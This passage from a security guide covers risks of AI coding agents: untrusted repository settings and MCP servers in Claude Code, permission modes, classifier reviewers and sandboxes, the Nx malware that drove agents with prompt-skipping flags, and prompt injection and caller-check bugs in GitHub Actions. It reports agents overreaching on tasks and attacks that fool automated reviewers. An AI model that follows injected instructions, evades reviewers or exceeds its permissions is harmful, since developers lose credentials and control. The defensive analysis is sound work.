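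It is hard for a tool to do nothing before the user decides whether to trust a project. In another case, listed by GitLab as CVE-2025-65099, Claude Code checked which version of the package manager Yarn was installed. Even that check was risky, because Yarn reads its configuration from the project, and the configuration could make it run code.

Utevsky sees the three fixes in the table as patches for one underlying mistake, that Claude Code accepts dangerous settings from project files. His report is inconsistent about whether the March fix stopped project files from setting `bypassPermissions`, a mode that lets the agent act without the usual approval prompts. According to one of his tables, it did, but according to another, project files could still request the mode, and Claude Code then showed a red warning with "No, exit" preselected.

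Anthropic's advisory supports the account that includes the warning. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) reports that Claude Code mistakenly read the permission mode from the repository before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33068* gives the same explanation and doesn't mention a ban on the setting. The ban came later. According to Anthropic, `bypassPermissions` took effect from any settings file until version 2.1.257, and Claude Code now ignores it in project files, including a project's local file. Utevsky tested a version earlier than 2.1.257.

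### Does accepting trust amount to consent?

Utevsky reported the behaviour he found to Anthropic, which declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Anthropic considers the trust dialog the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, and holds that a user who accepts it has consented to all of that configuration, including MCP servers. By this standard, code violates the boundary only if it runs before the user accepts.

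There is a good case for this position. The rule is simple to state and test, and Anthropic's past fixes are consistent with it. A developer who trusts a project will probably build it or run its tests soon, and both run the project's code with the developer's privileges. Blocking MCP servers would not prevent that. Shared configuration is also useful, and Anthropic encourages teams to commit a settings file so that everyone gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. Asking about each item separately would make users more likely to accept without reading.

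Utevsky doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to put the boundary there, but he argues that people can consent only to what someone has told them about, and that the dialog leaves out the most important fact. The dialog refers to files in the folder, but an MCP server can read anything on the computer that the user can. He thinks a reasonable person would take the question to be about the code in the folder and wouldn't expect a program to start immediately with access to their login keys.

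He also points to the red warning for `bypassPermissions`. That mode lets the agent use its built-in tools freely, but the model still has to decide to use them. Approving a project's MCP servers starts whatever programs the project names, without the model deciding anything, and Claude Code showed no similar warning for it. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces and that the warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them. This explains why only one has a warning, but it doesn't tell users which choice is riskier.

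The comparison with building and testing is the best argument for Anthropic's position, but the timing differs. A developer can read a project's code before building it. Many people open an unfamiliar repository in an agent because they want the agent to explain it, so they have to decide whether to trust it before they know enough to decide well. Anthropic's reasoning fits a team's own repository, because the members know who wrote the configuration, and Utevsky's fits a stranger's repository, but both get the same dialog.

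Anthropic could improve disclosure without moving its boundary. Claude Code's older dialog had a sentence about MCP servers and an answer that left them off, so restoring both should take little work. It is unknown how many decisions that would change. SecurityWeek likens the prompt to a browser's security warning, which it says almost everyone dismisses, but offers no figures. If most people do accept without reading, a safer preselected answer would probably help more than extra text. Users can benefit from a clearer dialog whether or not a vendor should call such a default a vulnerability.

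Utevsky also proposed stronger changes. Claude Code would ignore server approvals and "allow" rules in any file inside the project, show a separate MCP dialog with refusal preselected, and ask once about each new server.

### What a project can change in Claude Code now

Besides the ban on `bypassPermissions`, Anthropic has tightened several rules since Utevsky's test, including one on the project local file. This file is meant for the developer's own choices, but Utevsky pointed out that a repository can include one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code used to apply server approvals from a local file that Git wasn't tracking, even in a folder the user had never trusted. Since version 2.1.207, it generally waits for the user to trust the folder, then checks whether the file belongs to the repository.

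Anthropic now documents that project MCP servers have an approval prompt in interactive sessions, separate from the trust dialog. Claude Code ignores any approval stored in the repository while the folder is untrusted. These rules protect a developer against a project that declares a server but does not include its own approval for it.

They seem to offer less protection against a project that does both. Anthropic's rule about committed approvals applies only to untrusted folders. Once the user accepts the trust dialog, it appears that an approval in the repository counts and the separate prompt is not shown. The one-keypress sequence that Utevsky described may therefore still work. Sessions that can't show a prompt, such as headless ones, load the project's servers without asking the user.

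Most of the current rules depend on whether a setting makes the session stricter or looser. If a project's file denies an action or requires approval for it, Claude Code applies the rule immediately. This is sensible, because a restriction added by a stranger can at worst inconvenience the user. Allow rules, access to extra folders and most environment variables take effect only after the user trusts the folder. A project can also reject an MCP server from any settings file, and the rejection holds in every permission mode.

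Claude Code never accepts some settings from a project, such as the list of models that the user chooses from. Anthropic keeps this list out of project files so that a copied repository can't relabel the choices. Claude Code also limits what a project's MCP configuration can do with secrets. A project can include environment variables in the address of a remote server, which would be an easy way to send that server the user's keys. Claude Code substitutes an empty value for a set of known credentials, such as Anthropic and cloud provider keys, but still sends credentials stored under other names.

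Organisations can go further by using managed settings to turn off blanket approval of project servers and to name the servers that developers may use, as Utevsky recommends. He suggests that individuals do the same on their own computers. Secure managed configurations seem to be uncommon, at least in one company's experience. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that his company hadn't often seen them.

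Utevsky sees no legitimate reason to put server approvals or allow rules in a repository, whereas Anthropic presents committing shared permissions as normal. A reasonable compromise is for teams to commit the declaration of each MCP server, along with any deny rules, and let each developer approve the servers. Each developer then has to answer one more prompt per server, but the team doesn't get used to approvals arriving with the code.

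### Reviewing an unfamiliar repository

The following procedure is for a developer who wants to use an agent on code from someone they don't know.

1. **Read the repository before opening it in the agent tool.** The code-hosting site or a basic text editor will do. Oasis Security also suggests a disposable container or virtual machine, which should hold no credentials that matter.
2. **Prepare the tool.** Install updates, since the fixes described above protect only people who have them. Turn on workspace trust if it is off, and check that the new folder isn't inside one that the tool already trusts.
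3. **Find the files that can start programs.** Many are in folders whose names begin with a dot, which file browsers often hide. The table below lists common ones.
4. **Read the commands, not just the names.** A whole program can fit inside a line of configuration, leaving no separate script to inspect. Look for approvals, allow rules, changed server addresses and settings that name a program to run. If a command's purpose isn't clear, keep the folder restricted.
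5. **Trust as little as possible.** Choose the single folder rather than its parent, and reject any MCP servers that the work doesn't need.
6. **Check what loaded.** Claude Code can list the settings files in use and the servers it knows about. The project's MCP file alone isn't a complete guide, as Anthropic notes, because plugins and the user's own configuration can add servers.
7. **Review the same files again when they change.** This applies to updates from the project and to the agent's own edits. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises treating files that an agent has modified in a sandbox like a contribution from an untrusted outsider.

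| Where to look | What it can start or change |
| :- | :- |
| `.vscode` | Tasks that run when the folder opens, and settings that name programs for the editor to run |
| `.zed` | Language servers, MCP servers, tasks and debugging configurations |
| `.claude` | Server approvals, allow rules, hooks and environment variables |
| `.mcp.json` | MCP servers |
| `.gemini`, `.vibe` | Project configuration for Gemini CLI and Vibe, which can include MCP servers |
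| `Makefile`, `package.json`, Yarn configuration | Commands that run when someone builds the project or a tool calls the package manager |
| `.git/hooks` | Commands that run when the developer uses Git; an ordinary clone leaves these out, but an archive or an agent can add them |
| `.github/workflows` | Automated workflows on GitHub |

A developer who has already trusted a suspicious repository can't rely on the agent's logs to rule out harm, because an MCP server can act before the session visibly begins. Utevsky advises treating any past run on an untrusted repository as a possible compromise and replacing every credential the computer could reach. That is a lot of work for someone who has opened hundreds of repositories. A more practical start is to search the copies still on disk for the files in the table, and to replace credentials first on any machine where one of those files started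 a program that nobody can explain.

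## Choosing what an agent may do without asking

Once a developer has trusted a project and given the agent a task, the tool must determine which of the agent's actions need approval. Vendors have changed their defaults quickly. In October 2025, Cursor required approval for every terminal command unless the user chose otherwise. Claude Code also used to ask before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By November 2026, both tools used a second AI model to make many of these decisions.

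### Five settings, from strict to loose

| Setting | What runs without a prompt | Examples |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ask every time | Usually only reading and searching | Claude Code's Manual mode; Cursor's Allowlist mode with an empty list |
| Allow named commands | Reading, plus whatever the allowlist names | Cursor's Allowlist mode; allow rules in Claude Code |
| Let a classifier decide | Whatever a second AI model judges acceptable | Auto mode in Claude Code; Auto-review in Cursor and Codex; Assisted permissions in VS Code |
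| Allow everything inside a sandbox | Anything the sandbox permits | Codex with its sandbox on and approval prompts off |
| Allow everything | Everything, with a few exceptions in some tools | `bypassPermissions` in Claude Code; Run Everything in Cursor; YOLO mode in Gemini CLI |

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how Claude Code uses a classifier, a model that judges actions before the agent carries them out. Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then lets the agent read files and edit the project, except for some protected files, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

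When Claude Code itself calls the classifier, it passes on the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It leaves out the web pages and files the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't reach the classifier directly. Cursor's classifier can open files, so it can check what a script does before the agent runs it, but an attacker's text may also reach the classifier this way.

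A sandbox limits which files a command can change and which network addresses it can contact, and the operating system usually enforces these limits. Approval settings, by contrast, control only whether a command runs. The order in the table is a rough guide to safety, because an agent that runs freely in a tight sandbox can do less damage than one whose user approves every request.

### Defaults in five tools

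The next table gives the defaults for interactive sessions. It draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes*, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, and two Google pages, *Gemini CLI settings* and *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

| Tool and date of documentation | Default mode | Network access | Sandbox |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Auto mode: a classifier decides | The classifier allows read-only web requests and reviews others; sandboxed commands have no access unless it approves the sites they name | Built in for shell commands; separate from the mode |
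| Codex, June 2026 | Works freely in the project folder and asks before going beyond it | Off | On |
| Cursor, November 2026 | Auto-review: allowlist first, then sandbox, then classifier | Sandboxed commands can reach a built-in list of development sites | On for shell commands that can work within it |
| Copilot in VS Code, November 2026 | Manual permissions: asks unless a built-in or user rule approves the action | Asks before fetching from a new site; sandboxed commands have access | Optional, in preview on most systems |
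| Gemini CLI, July 2026 | Asks before changing files or running commands | No separate limit on approved commands; the default macOS sandbox also allows access | Off |

Cursor made Auto-review its recommended default on 29 May 2026. A week earlier, it had deprecated its Ask Every Time mode, which new users can no longer choose. Yet in September, Cursor's security documentation still described terminal commands as needing approval by default. A user who read only that page would expect approval prompts that might never appear.

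The defaults also depend on how the developer starts a session. In the VS Code window for managing several agents, a session can work in a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository. VS Code runs every worktree session in "Allow all" mode. The separate copy protects the developer's unfinished edits, but not the keys and other files on the same computer. In headless mode, by contrast, recent versions of Claude Code start in Manual mode and refuse any action that would need approval, unless the developer has set up a rule or program to approve it.

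Fewer people now use Gemini CLI because Google stopped serving free and consumer accounts on 18 June 2026 and moved them to a new tool, Antigravity CLI (TechRadar, *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0*). Organisations with certain licences and people with paid API keys kept access (Virtualization Review, *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands*, 2026). Google's July settings list shows the folder-trust check as on by default, but its page about the check describes it as off.

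### What an allowlist entry permits

An allowlist entry often specifies only the beginning of a command, so its effect depends on what can follow. Python, for example, is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, so an entry for `python` lets the agent write a program and run it. That program can delete files, read keys or contact a server, even if the user never allowed the commands that normally do those things.

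*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's configuration permanently allowed a command that starts a second agent with no sandbox and no approval prompts.

Package managers raise a similar problem, because their "run" commands execute whatever a project file specifies. Claude Code's auto mode therefore suspends rules that allow all shell commands, whole interpreters or package-manager run commands. It restores these rules when the user changes mode, so a developer who leaves auto mode to get past one block brings them all back.

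OpenAI recommends entries for precise commands, such as the one that runs a particular tool's tests. But even a precise test command runs whatever the test files contain, and the agent can usually edit those files. Rewording the entry can't prevent this, though a sandbox can limit what the tests do.

Wildcards, symbols that stand for any text, widen an entry further. In Gemini CLI, one wildcard rule can cover every tool from every MCP server, according to Google's *Policy engine*. Such a rule would also cover servers the user adds later. Google also warns against underscores in MCP server names, because Gemini CLI can misread the name and a security rule may then silently fail to apply.

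Tools also have to work out what a line of shell code will do before they can match it to a rule. One line can contain several commands. VS Code approves the line automatically only if a rule allows each command it finds and no rule blocks automatic approval for any of them. But Microsoft says VS Code can miss some commands and disguised ones can evade its rules. Microsoft describes automatic terminal approval as a convenience and not a security boundary. In 2025, Cursor said much the same about its allowlist.

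### Deny rules differ between tools

A deny rule in Claude Code blocks a matching action in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`. In VS Code, setting a terminal rule to `false` makes the command require approval rather than blocking it. Copilot sessions may skip that approval, because the tool can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the rule. Gemini CLI applies the matching rule with the highest priority, so a user's allow rule can override a lower-priority deny rule. When Gemini CLI denies a tool completely, it also hides the tool from the model.

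Cursor's Auto-review accepts instructions in plain English, such as a request to review every command that changes a cloud account. These are easier to write than patterns and can cover commands that the user didn't think to list, but the classifier that interprets them can make mistakes. Claude Code's classifier also applies limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push". Anthropic warns that such a limit can disappear when the tool shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

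Deny rules work best for a few actions that the agent should never take. They can't replace a strict default because, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, people always overlook something.

### Approvals that last beyond one task

Approval prompts often let the user save the answer. In Copilot sessions, the usual choice is to allow an action once, but the user can extend the approval to the rest of the session or to all future sessions. A permanent approval for a terminal command goes into the user's VS Code settings, so it still applies after a restart and in other projects.

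Gemini CLI offers permanent approvals only if the user turns that option on. An approval given in one mode then also applies in every looser mode. An approval given in the read-only planning mode applies in every mode, because Google treats it as a sign that the user trusts the tool in general. A user who sees planning as the cautious mode might not expect this.

Answering one prompt can also change the mode. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user objected to a checkbox on approval prompts labelled "Enable Auto-review". Cursor ticked the box by default, and clicking "Run" without unticking it changed the user's global mode, even if they had chosen Allowlist. Cursor's representative agreed that this wasn't clear enough about consent, and also said that Auto-review still checks risky commands and that Cursor remembers when a user unticks the box.

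Users can limit these effects by approving actions one at a time or for one session, and by clearing saved approvals now and then. VS Code has a command that resets them all.

### How closely people read prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an earlier article, Anthropic put the figure at roughly 93%. Most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them, so these rates don't prove that people approve without reading.

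Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

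Testers paid less attention as prompts accumulated, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so developers at work may do better. But the testers' early rate was also low, and better motivation might not close a sixfold gap.

When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may just want a different design, so this rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But it suggests that users engage more with a meaningful choice than with a stream of separate commands.

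Many developers respond to frequent permission prompts by switching them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic reported that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Individual developers may be granting more permissions as they gain experience, or the mix of users may be changing.

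### Prompts per day and attention per prompt

Suppose a developer's agents take 1,000 actions a day, half of which only read files, and the developer will spend 20 minutes a day on approvals. If every action needed approval, the developer would have 1.2 seconds to review each one. If the agents could read files without asking, the developer would have 2.4 seconds for each remaining action. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have required approval. An automatic reviewer rejected seven of the 720. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

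| Arrangement | Prompts per day | Time for each prompt |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Ask about everything except reading | 500 | 2.4 seconds |
| Ask only when an action would leave the sandbox | 72 | About 17 seconds |
| Let an automatic reviewer handle those requests first | 0.3 | As long as the developer needs |

In 2.4 seconds, a developer can recognise a familiar command but can't check a script. In 17 seconds, they can read a short command and think about its purpose. With the automatic reviewer, a prompt arrives about once every three days, so the developer has time to investigate it properly.

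If the reviewer's seven rejections in the snapshot were right, about one request in 103 deserved refusal. The developer in the middle row would see such a request roughly every day and a half, hidden among a hundred harmless ones. These ratios depend on the work and the sandbox, as Trębacz and colleagues note, so a team should count its own prompts before relying on them.

Fewer prompts also let agents do more, which gives them more chances to cause harm. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed 910 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116, so agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands for auto mode to miss as many as the testers did. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which is far less than an eightfold increase, though code changes are an imperfect measure of agent activity.

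### How reliable classifiers are

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its models against prompt injection, using 72 scenarios run ten times against each model. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in `bypassPermissions` mode, which runs without the classifier. Because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds.

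The same test shows a clearer effect in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, chose to publish this comparison. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, which Anthropic notes could change the results.

Attacks aimed at the classifier itself succeed more often. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested this for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of cases in which an agent went too far in pursuing its task, but their testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The researchers don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees,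 or to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### Replacing prompts with a sandbox

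A sandbox lets an agent do routine work without asking because it limits what the agent can reach. Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by up to 84% in Anthropic's internal testing, according to *Anthropic's Claude Code Is Transforming Secure Code Execution with Sandboxing* (joshuaberkowitz.us). In OpenAI's snapshot, about 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox. Both figures come from the vendors' own staff, whose projects may suit their sandboxes unusually well.

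Sandboxes differ in what they cover. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*. In Copilot sessions, the sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, and users can extend it to some MCP servers, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. To confine everything, a developer has to run the whole tool in a container or virtual machine.

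Many sandboxes restrict writing more tightly than reading. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile confines changes to the project folder but allows broad reading and network access. This profile can stop an agent from damaging other projects, but not from sending their contents elsewhere. Copilot's sandbox also allows outbound connections by default, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. Codex turns the network off, which makes it much harder to send stolen data.

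Cursor's default is in between. Its agent can read files outside the project without approval, although users have been able to change this since October 2026. Sandboxed commands can contact only a built-in list of sites, mostly for downloading packages and tools. This limits where stolen data can be sent, but the list includes large hosting services where anyone can open an account, so an attacker could still receive data there. A user who handles secrets can restrict commands to a shorter list.

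A sandbox also needs a rule for commands that it blocks. Cursor may run the command again outside the sandbox after its classifier reviews it. Gemini CLI asks the user to approve the specific extra access. Claude Code can also retry outside the sandbox, and an existing allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. A broad allow rule can therefore let the commands it covers run outside the sandbox, unless the user turns on the strict setting that prevents these retries.

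These limits take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuration. A team whose builds constantly need access to new sites or folders may lose patience and turn the sandbox off.

### The Copilot setting and the Nx malware

In August 2025, Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773, a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot that the security researcher Johann Rehberger and others had reported. VS Code had an experimental setting that automatically approved all of the agent's tools. It was off by default, but a settings file inside the project could turn it on, and Copilot could edit project files without approval. A prompt injection could therefore lead the agent to turn on the setting and then run commands on the developer's computer without asking.

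The default was strict, but the agent could change it, so a tool's permission settings need stronger protection than ordinary project files. Microsoft now advises users to require approval for edits to sensitive configuration, and VS Code shows a warning when someone first turns on global auto-approval. Codex makes its configuration folder in the project read-only. Claude Code protects a list of files and folders, including those for VS Code settings and Git, and a user's allow rules can't approve changes to them in advance.

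The second case was a real attack. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects. Installing one ran a program that stole credentials. It also looked for command-line agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, started them with flags that skip permission prompts, and instructed them to search the computer for valuable files.

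The victims' approval settings made no difference because the malware started the agents with its own. The malware already had the developer's privileges, so all it gained from the agents was a flexible search tool that the attackers didn't have to write. Claude Code's warning about `bypassPermissions` appears only in interactive sessions, so a program can avoid it by running Claude Code in headless mode.

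An organisation can remove this shortcut by blocking the permissive modes centrally. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have settings for this, and GitHub added one for Copilot CLI and VS Code in June 2026 (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). The setting has to be stored where the developer's own programs can't edit it. Even then, malware could search the computer without an agent's help, so a block would have made the Nx attack less convenient but would not have prevented the theft.

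### More prompts or firmer limits

Permission prompts are useful because a developer may have information that a classifier can't get, such as that a database is in use or that a colleague hasn't finished a change. Classifiers also make the same mistakes for everyone, so an attacker who finds a way past one can use the same method against many people. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

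But that knowledge helps only if the user reads the prompt, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. With more prompts, users would read each one less carefully. The evidence favours a sandbox for routine work, with prompts only for actions that are rare and hard to undo. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell automatic approval, so independent tests with developers working on their own projects would be valuable. The argument for sandboxes depends less on those companies' figures, because a command without network access can't send out a key even if the user didn't read the prompt.

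| Situation | Suitable setting |
| :- | :- |
| Exploring unfamiliar code | Read-only access, with the network off |
| Everyday work on a project under version control | Free action inside a sandbox, with a person or classifier deciding on exceptions |
| A long task with nobody watching | A classifier and a sandbox together, with no credentials beyond those the task needs |
| Releasing software, changing live systems or deleting shared data | Ask every time |
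| A fixed, repeated job in headless mode | Named commands only, with automatic refusal of the rest |
| An experiment on a disposable machine with no secrets and no internet access | Allow everything |

A developer whose tool has no working sandbox should use a classifier for ordinary tasks if one is available, since it far outperformed the testers. If there is no classifier either, a short allowlist of exact commands will at least reduce the number of prompts.

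Developers can also mix settings within one session. In Claude Code, a rule that requires approval still produces a prompt in auto mode. A developer can therefore let the classifier handle routine commands and keep a prompt for code pushes, which happen a few times a day and are worth reviewing.

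## Deciding who can start an agent in an automated workflow

In an automated workflow, nobody is present to answer an approval prompt, so the maintainer has to decide in advance who can start the agent. On a public project, one line copied into the configuration can let anyone with a GitHub account start it.

### Events that strangers can cause

Each workflow file lists the events that start the workflow. Only people with write access to a repository can push code to it, but on most public projects anyone can open an issue, write a comment, or open a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. People without write access make the change in a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account, and open the pull request from there.

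An event is more dangerous if the run it starts can use the repository's secrets, such as stored keys. The table below draws on the guides *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* by Wiz, a cloud security company, and *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* by Apache, the open-source foundation.

| Event | Can a stranger cause it? | Can the run use secrets? |
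| :- | :- | :- |
| New issue (`issues`) | Yes | Yes |
| Comment on an issue or pull request (`issue_comment`) | Yes | Yes |
| New discussion, or a comment in one | Yes | Yes |
| Pull request from a fork (`pull_request`) | Yes | No |
| Pull request from a fork (`pull_request_target`) | Yes | Yes |
| Start or end of another workflow (`workflow_run`) | Indirectly | Yes |
| Push to the repository (`push`) | No | Yes |

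GitHub withholds secrets from an ordinary `pull_request` run that comes from a fork. An agent usually needs one of those secrets, the model provider's key, and can't run without it. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* notes that on public repositories its review workflow therefore covers only pull requests from branches of the same repository.

A maintainer who wants the agent to review outsiders' changes too may switch to `pull_request_target`, which supplies the secrets but removes the protection against every stranger. The `workflow_run` event can do the same less visibly. A stranger's pull request may start a harmless test run without secrets, and when that run ends, it may trigger an agent that has them.

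GitHub can also hold workflows on outsiders' pull requests until a maintainer approves them. One version of this setting covers only first-time contributors. OWASP considers that version weak because an attacker can get a typo fix accepted and then submit something harmful without approval. OWASP recommends requiring approval for all external contributors.

### How a caller check works

A caller check runs between the event and the agent's start. The action identifies the account that caused the event and queries GitHub for that account's access to the repository. If the account has write access, the agent starts; otherwise, the run fails before the model processes any input.

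Write access is a sensible threshold for starting an agent that changes code. Such an agent could give a stranger a great deal of power, but it adds little for people with write access, who can already change the code themselves.

Anthropic's claude-code-action also rejects automated accounts unless the maintainer has listed them. Anthropic says this keeps bots from starting the agent in a loop.

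A trigger phrase doesn't restrict who can start an agent. In interactive mode, the action waits for someone to mention "@claude", which a stranger can type as easily as a maintainer can. If the workflow file contains a prompt, the action runs in automation mode and doesn't wait for a mention.

No one directly triggers a scheduled run. GitHub attributes the run to a repository user, usually the person who last changed the schedule, and Anthropic's action skips the write-access check for it. A nightly job that reads the day's new issues can therefore start even if strangers wrote all of them.

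### When the caller didn't write the text

A caller check controls when an agent runs and for whom, but it doesn't establish who wrote the agent's input. If a stranger reports a bug and a maintainer replies asking the agent to investigate, the check succeeds because the maintainer has write access, and the agent then reads the stranger's report.

OpenAI's *Security*, written for its codex-action, discusses a similar arrangement in which a maintainer starts the agent by labeling an outsider's issue. It counts this as manual approval but warns that the text may still be hostile. A pull request's description can contain a comment that GitHub doesn't display but the model can read. Commit messages and screenshots can also contain instructions, and few reviewers check them all.

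Anthropic's action removes several kinds of hidden text from the model's input. In *Security*, Anthropic says it expects people to find new ways around this filter and advises maintainers to review the raw text before the model receives it. By default, the agent receives everyone's comments, but maintainers can limit it to comments from people they list.

A pull request can supply an agent with settings as well as text. Debian's *CVE-2026-47751* describes a bug in Anthropic's action before version 1.0.74. The action fetched the pull request's version of the project, read its MCP configuration and enabled every server listed there. When a maintainer asked for a review, the pull request's author could run a program on the runner and take the workflow's secrets. This is the same workspace trust problem, but the maintainer never saw a trust dialog. Anthropic's fix restores the project's own configuration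 files before the agent starts.

Text can also change after the maintainer has approved it. RyotaK found that someone able to edit issues could alter a trusted user's issue after it had started the workflow but before the agent read it. RyotaK reports that Anthropic now ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger. Jha describes another timing problem in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*. People with GitHub's triage role help manage issues but can't change code. They couldn't start the agent, but they could wait for a maintainer to start it and then get new text into the run.

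### Three vendors' actions compared

Wiz examined the most popular AI actions and found that only claude-code-action and codex-action have a built-in check on who can start the agent. Both allow only accounts with write access unless the maintainer relaxes the check. Google's run-gemini-cli has no such check, so anyone who can trigger the workflow can start the agent unless the maintainer adds a condition to the workflow.

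| | claude-code-action | codex-action | run-gemini-cli |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Who can start it by default | People with write access | People with write access | Anyone who can cause the event |
| Option that admits more people | `allowed_non_write_users`, with names or a wildcard | `allow-users`, with names or a wildcard | None needed |
| Option that admits bots | `allowed_bots`, with names or a wildcard | `allow-bots` for GitHub's own workflow bot; `allow-bot-users` for others, by name only | None needed |
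| Vendor's main warning | Admitting people without write access is a "significant security risk" | Strangers may inject instructions or use up the project's API quota | Treat issues and pull requests from non-collaborators as untrusted |

In these options, an asterisk is a wildcard that stands for every account. Anthropic's *Usage*, a list of the action's inputs, marks `allowed_non_write_users` as "RISKY". The option works only if the maintainer also supplies a GitHub token in the workflow file, so a maintainer who writes the file by hand has to add two lines deliberately, but someone who copies a complete example gets both.

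OpenAI has tightened its option for letting bots start an agent, while Anthropic has loosened its rules. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* described `allow-bots` as letting in GitHub Apps and bot accounts in general. By September 2026, the same option covered only `github-actions[bot]`, the account that GitHub's own workflows use. Maintainers must now name any other bot individually, because the newer option doesn't accept a wildcard. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Security* (2025) stated that bots couldn't trigger the action, but maintainers can now allow named bots or all bots.

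Google leaves the decision to the maintainer. Google says its example workflow starts sorting as soon as anyone opens or reopens an issue. Its *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* recommends that a maintainer start pull request reviews deliberately and advises against running them on forks. It also tells maintainers to set a variable that marks the workspace as trusted, either immediately if all the input comes from trusted people or after tightening the workflow if it doesn't. The variable has the same value in both cases, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether anyone tightened the workflow.

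Checking who started an agent matters more when the agent can do more. Google's run-gemini-cli action has no built-in caller check, and according to Wiz, it can write files, push code and open pull requests by default. GitHub's ai-inference action also lacks a caller check, but it can't write files, run commands or push code. Google's action would therefore benefit most from a built-in check, though Wiz recommends that every vendor include one by default.

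Until Google adds a check on who can start the agent, maintainers can write their own. The Flutter app framework's *Gemini Dispatch* workflow ignores pull requests from forks. It accepts commands in comments only from human accounts that GitHub lists as the project's owner, members or collaborators, and it excludes Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies. It doesn't respond to issues.

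These labels roughly, but not exactly, match write access. A collaborator may have only the triage role, for example. A maintainer who needs to require write access has to look up the account's actual permission, as the actions from Anthropic and OpenAI do.

Actions from the same vendor don't all have the same protection, even when their names are similar. Anthropic's lower-level claude-code-base-action doesn't check the caller or restore the project's own configuration. Wiz also lists Anthropic's security-review action among those without a caller check.

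### The bug in the treatment of bots

The first problem in RyotaK's June 2026 report was a programming mistake in Anthropic's write-access check. The check approved any account whose name ended in GitHub's suffix for bots, without looking up the account's permissions. The code treated any GitHub App, the kind of program behind such accounts, as one that a repository administrator had installed.

That assumption is wrong on public repositories. Anyone can register an app and install it on their own repository. The app can then open issues on other people's public projects, as any user can. A stranger's app could therefore pass a check that would have rejected the stranger's own account.

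Interactive mode rejected the app because of the second check, which required a human caller. Automation mode didn't have that check yet, so workflows in that mode were exposed even if their maintainers had never changed the options for admitting callers. Anthropic's own repositories were exposed too, including the one that holds the action's source code. An attacker who took over that repository could have passed malicious code to every project that used the action.

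Anthropic's first fix, on 16 January 2026, added the human check to automation mode. Several rounds of bypasses and fixes followed between February and April, and RyotaK gives version 1.0.94 as the release that contains all the fixes. A project that last updated in January would have only the first fix. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 for severity under CVSS 4.0, a standard scoring system, and paid RyotaK $3,800 plus a $1,000 bonus.

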